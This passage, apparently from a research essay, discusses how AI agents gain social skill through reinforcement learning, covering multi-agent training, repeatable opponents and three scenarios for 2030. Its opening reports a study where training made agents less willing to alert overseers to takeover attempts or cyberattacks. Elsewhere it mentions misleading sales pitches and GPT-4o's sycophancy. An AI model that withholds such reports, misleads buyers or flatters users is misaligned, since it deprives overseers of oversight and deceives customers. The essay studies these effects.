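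Training changed how the agents dealt with each other. The share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, lead roles rose from about 1% to 11% of hires, and the leads became the main channels for information. The agents also reasoned more about one another and offered more help. Much of this would count as social skill in an office, though the agents were all copies with the same goal.

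The agents got worse in one respect, becoming less likely to report a takeover attempt or a cyberattack to people outside the organisation. Zarov and colleagues tested three situations in which an agent might alert a human overseer. In the third, a whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell partway through training and then recovered. The agents almost always refused to take part in harm themselves, and at every stage of training at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. The researchers suspect that reporting fell because nothing in training rewarded it. Their experiments can't confirm this, and they plan to try rewarding reporting.

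The Avalon result suggests that cooperative training has side effects too, so a developer who drops contests for safety's sake still has to check for them. The misleading sales pitches in El and Zou's study had made side effects look like a reason to avoid competition in particular.

### Repeatable opponents

Some kinds of social practice also suit RL better because they are easier to repeat. In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel considers why models learned to use ordinary websites so much more slowly than they learned to code, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each have an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would soon block a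 thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build replicas of websites, but this takes a lot of labour.

Patel concedes that pretraining also included less high-quality visual data and that video quickly fills models' memory, so repeatability may explain only part of the delay. The argument is stronger for his other examples. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times with small changes, and a new business may take years to succeed or fail.

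Haggling falls between the two. Suppose a person paid $15 an hour plays the buyer for five minutes. Each negotiation then costs $1.25, and the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek-R1-Zero made would cost about $6.6 million, which a large developer could afford. The bigger difficulty is that GRPO compares attempts from the same starting point, and a buyer who has just heard 63 opening offers won't respond to the next one as if it were the first. Using 64 different buyers solves this but adds noise, since an attempt may do well only because its buyer was easier to persuade.

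A copy of the model doesn't remember the previous attempt unless the developer wants it to, and the developer can restart a negotiation from any message. This makes contests against copies far easier to scale than practice with people, which should raise $c$. But a copy can play a buyer believably only to the extent that it has learned how buyers behave. It learned that mostly from human text, so this training still depends on imitation to supply the opponents.

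The differences between copies and people would matter less if the model also dealt with other models in actual use, as El and Zou think may happen in shopping. If that market grows, developers will have a commercial reason to train models to bargain, and practice against other models will resemble what they do in use. If agents mostly exchange fixed prices through ordinary software instead, $c$ will probably be lower.

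Learning from deployment would avoid the need for simulated opponents. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's compute goes to running models for customers, and he thinks it wasteful that models learn so little from it. Ashvin Nair of Cursor made a similar case to Latent Space in December 2025, describing models that encounter a bug or a user's mistake once and store the lesson in their weights. Since the people a model serves are also agents, $m$ could rise sharply, but $c$ would probably fall because most customers want help and aren't competing with the model. Learning from customers would also risk more sycophancy like GPT-4o's.

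### Three outcomes

Future systems could get their social skill in three broad ways. The numbers below are illustrations for a model in 2030, chosen to show how the share of skill that comes from competition would differ across the three.

| Outcome | $r$ | $m$ | $c$ | Competitive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with mostly solitary RL | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25% |
| Contests added for particular skills | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5% |
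| Learning mainly from experience | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9.5% |

A higher RL share by itself would say little about which is happening, because $r$ could be 50% or 80% in any of them.

### Imitation with mostly solitary RL

In this outcome, models continue to learn about people from text and human feedback, while RL on maths, code and office work teaches them to reason before they respond. This outcome depends on social understanding improving with general ability, as Brown expects and Pachocki's account of pretraining also suggests. GPT-5.5 already scored higher on average than SocialRL's specialists, although OpenAI hasn't said whether the model's training included negotiation practice.

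Brown also disputes the idea that RL helps only where a program can check the answer. He points to Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, which does well without an easy measure of success. This shows that RL can produce good work on a loosely defined task, but OpenAI may have trained the tool on tasks much like the ones it performs, so it doesn't show that practice at maths makes a model tactful.

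Patel doubts that skill will carry over from short, repeatable tasks to something like running a campaign. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts may get worse when handling long ones, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

By 2028, the clearest evidence that competition supplies little social skill would be a new base model that, before any RL, tracked beliefs as well as people do on tests like John's book. The case would be stronger if models with no practice in contests bargained with real people as well as models that had practised. A large developer could settle much of the question by publishing its RL mixture and showing that contests made up less than 1% of it.

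### Contests added for particular skills

Sutskever's remarks fit this outcome best. He told Patel that older forms of self-play were "too narrow", useful only for "negotiation, conflict, certain social skills, strategizing, that kind of stuff". He meant this as a criticism of self-play as a route to general intelligence, but it is close to a recommendation of self-play as a source of social skill. He also suggested that competition could make agents more varied, because an agent that sees what its rivals are trying has a reason to try something else. This might counteract the narrowing that ordinary RL causes.

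Developers will use contests regularly in training only if they improve results with people or with other companies' agents by enough to justify the extra testing. SocialRL and the hidden-role games suggest that the gains are real but limited to particular skills. A developer would then give bargaining its own stage of RL on top of a general model, much as Cursor does for programming.

The evidence to look for by 2028 is a frontier developer's report that it used such a training stage for a released product, with a comparison to training without it. A trial with human buyers would be more convincing than another tournament between models, especially if it measured whether the buyers came back. If developers used contests only for debate or finding errors in maths, competition's share of training might rise without adding much social skill.

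### Learning mainly from experience

Silver and Sutton are the main supporters of this outcome. Patel and Nair want part of it, since they would keep the pretrained model and let it continue to learn on the job. The outcome depends mainly on models learning much more from each experience. Patel estimates that they learn about a millionth as efficiently as humans during training, and a system that inefficient can't learn from the few hundred important conversations a manager has in a year.

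It also needs experience in simulations to carry over to real life. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes a future in which models excel at everything people turn into a benchmark or a training environment, but a persistent gap between simulation and reality keeps them from excelling at anything else. He thinks this is unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent in practice.

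Timing is the strongest reason to doubt this outcome before 2030. When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person, Sutskever said "5 to 20" years, which is 2030 to 2045 counting from November 2025. A deployed product could make progress toward this sooner by updating its weights from customers' conversations and getting measurably better with the same customers over several months.

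A more radical test would be whether an agent with no pretraining on human text could learn to cooperate with people it had never met, including people who didn't adapt to it. A superhuman game player from Ineffable Intelligence wouldn't meet this test.
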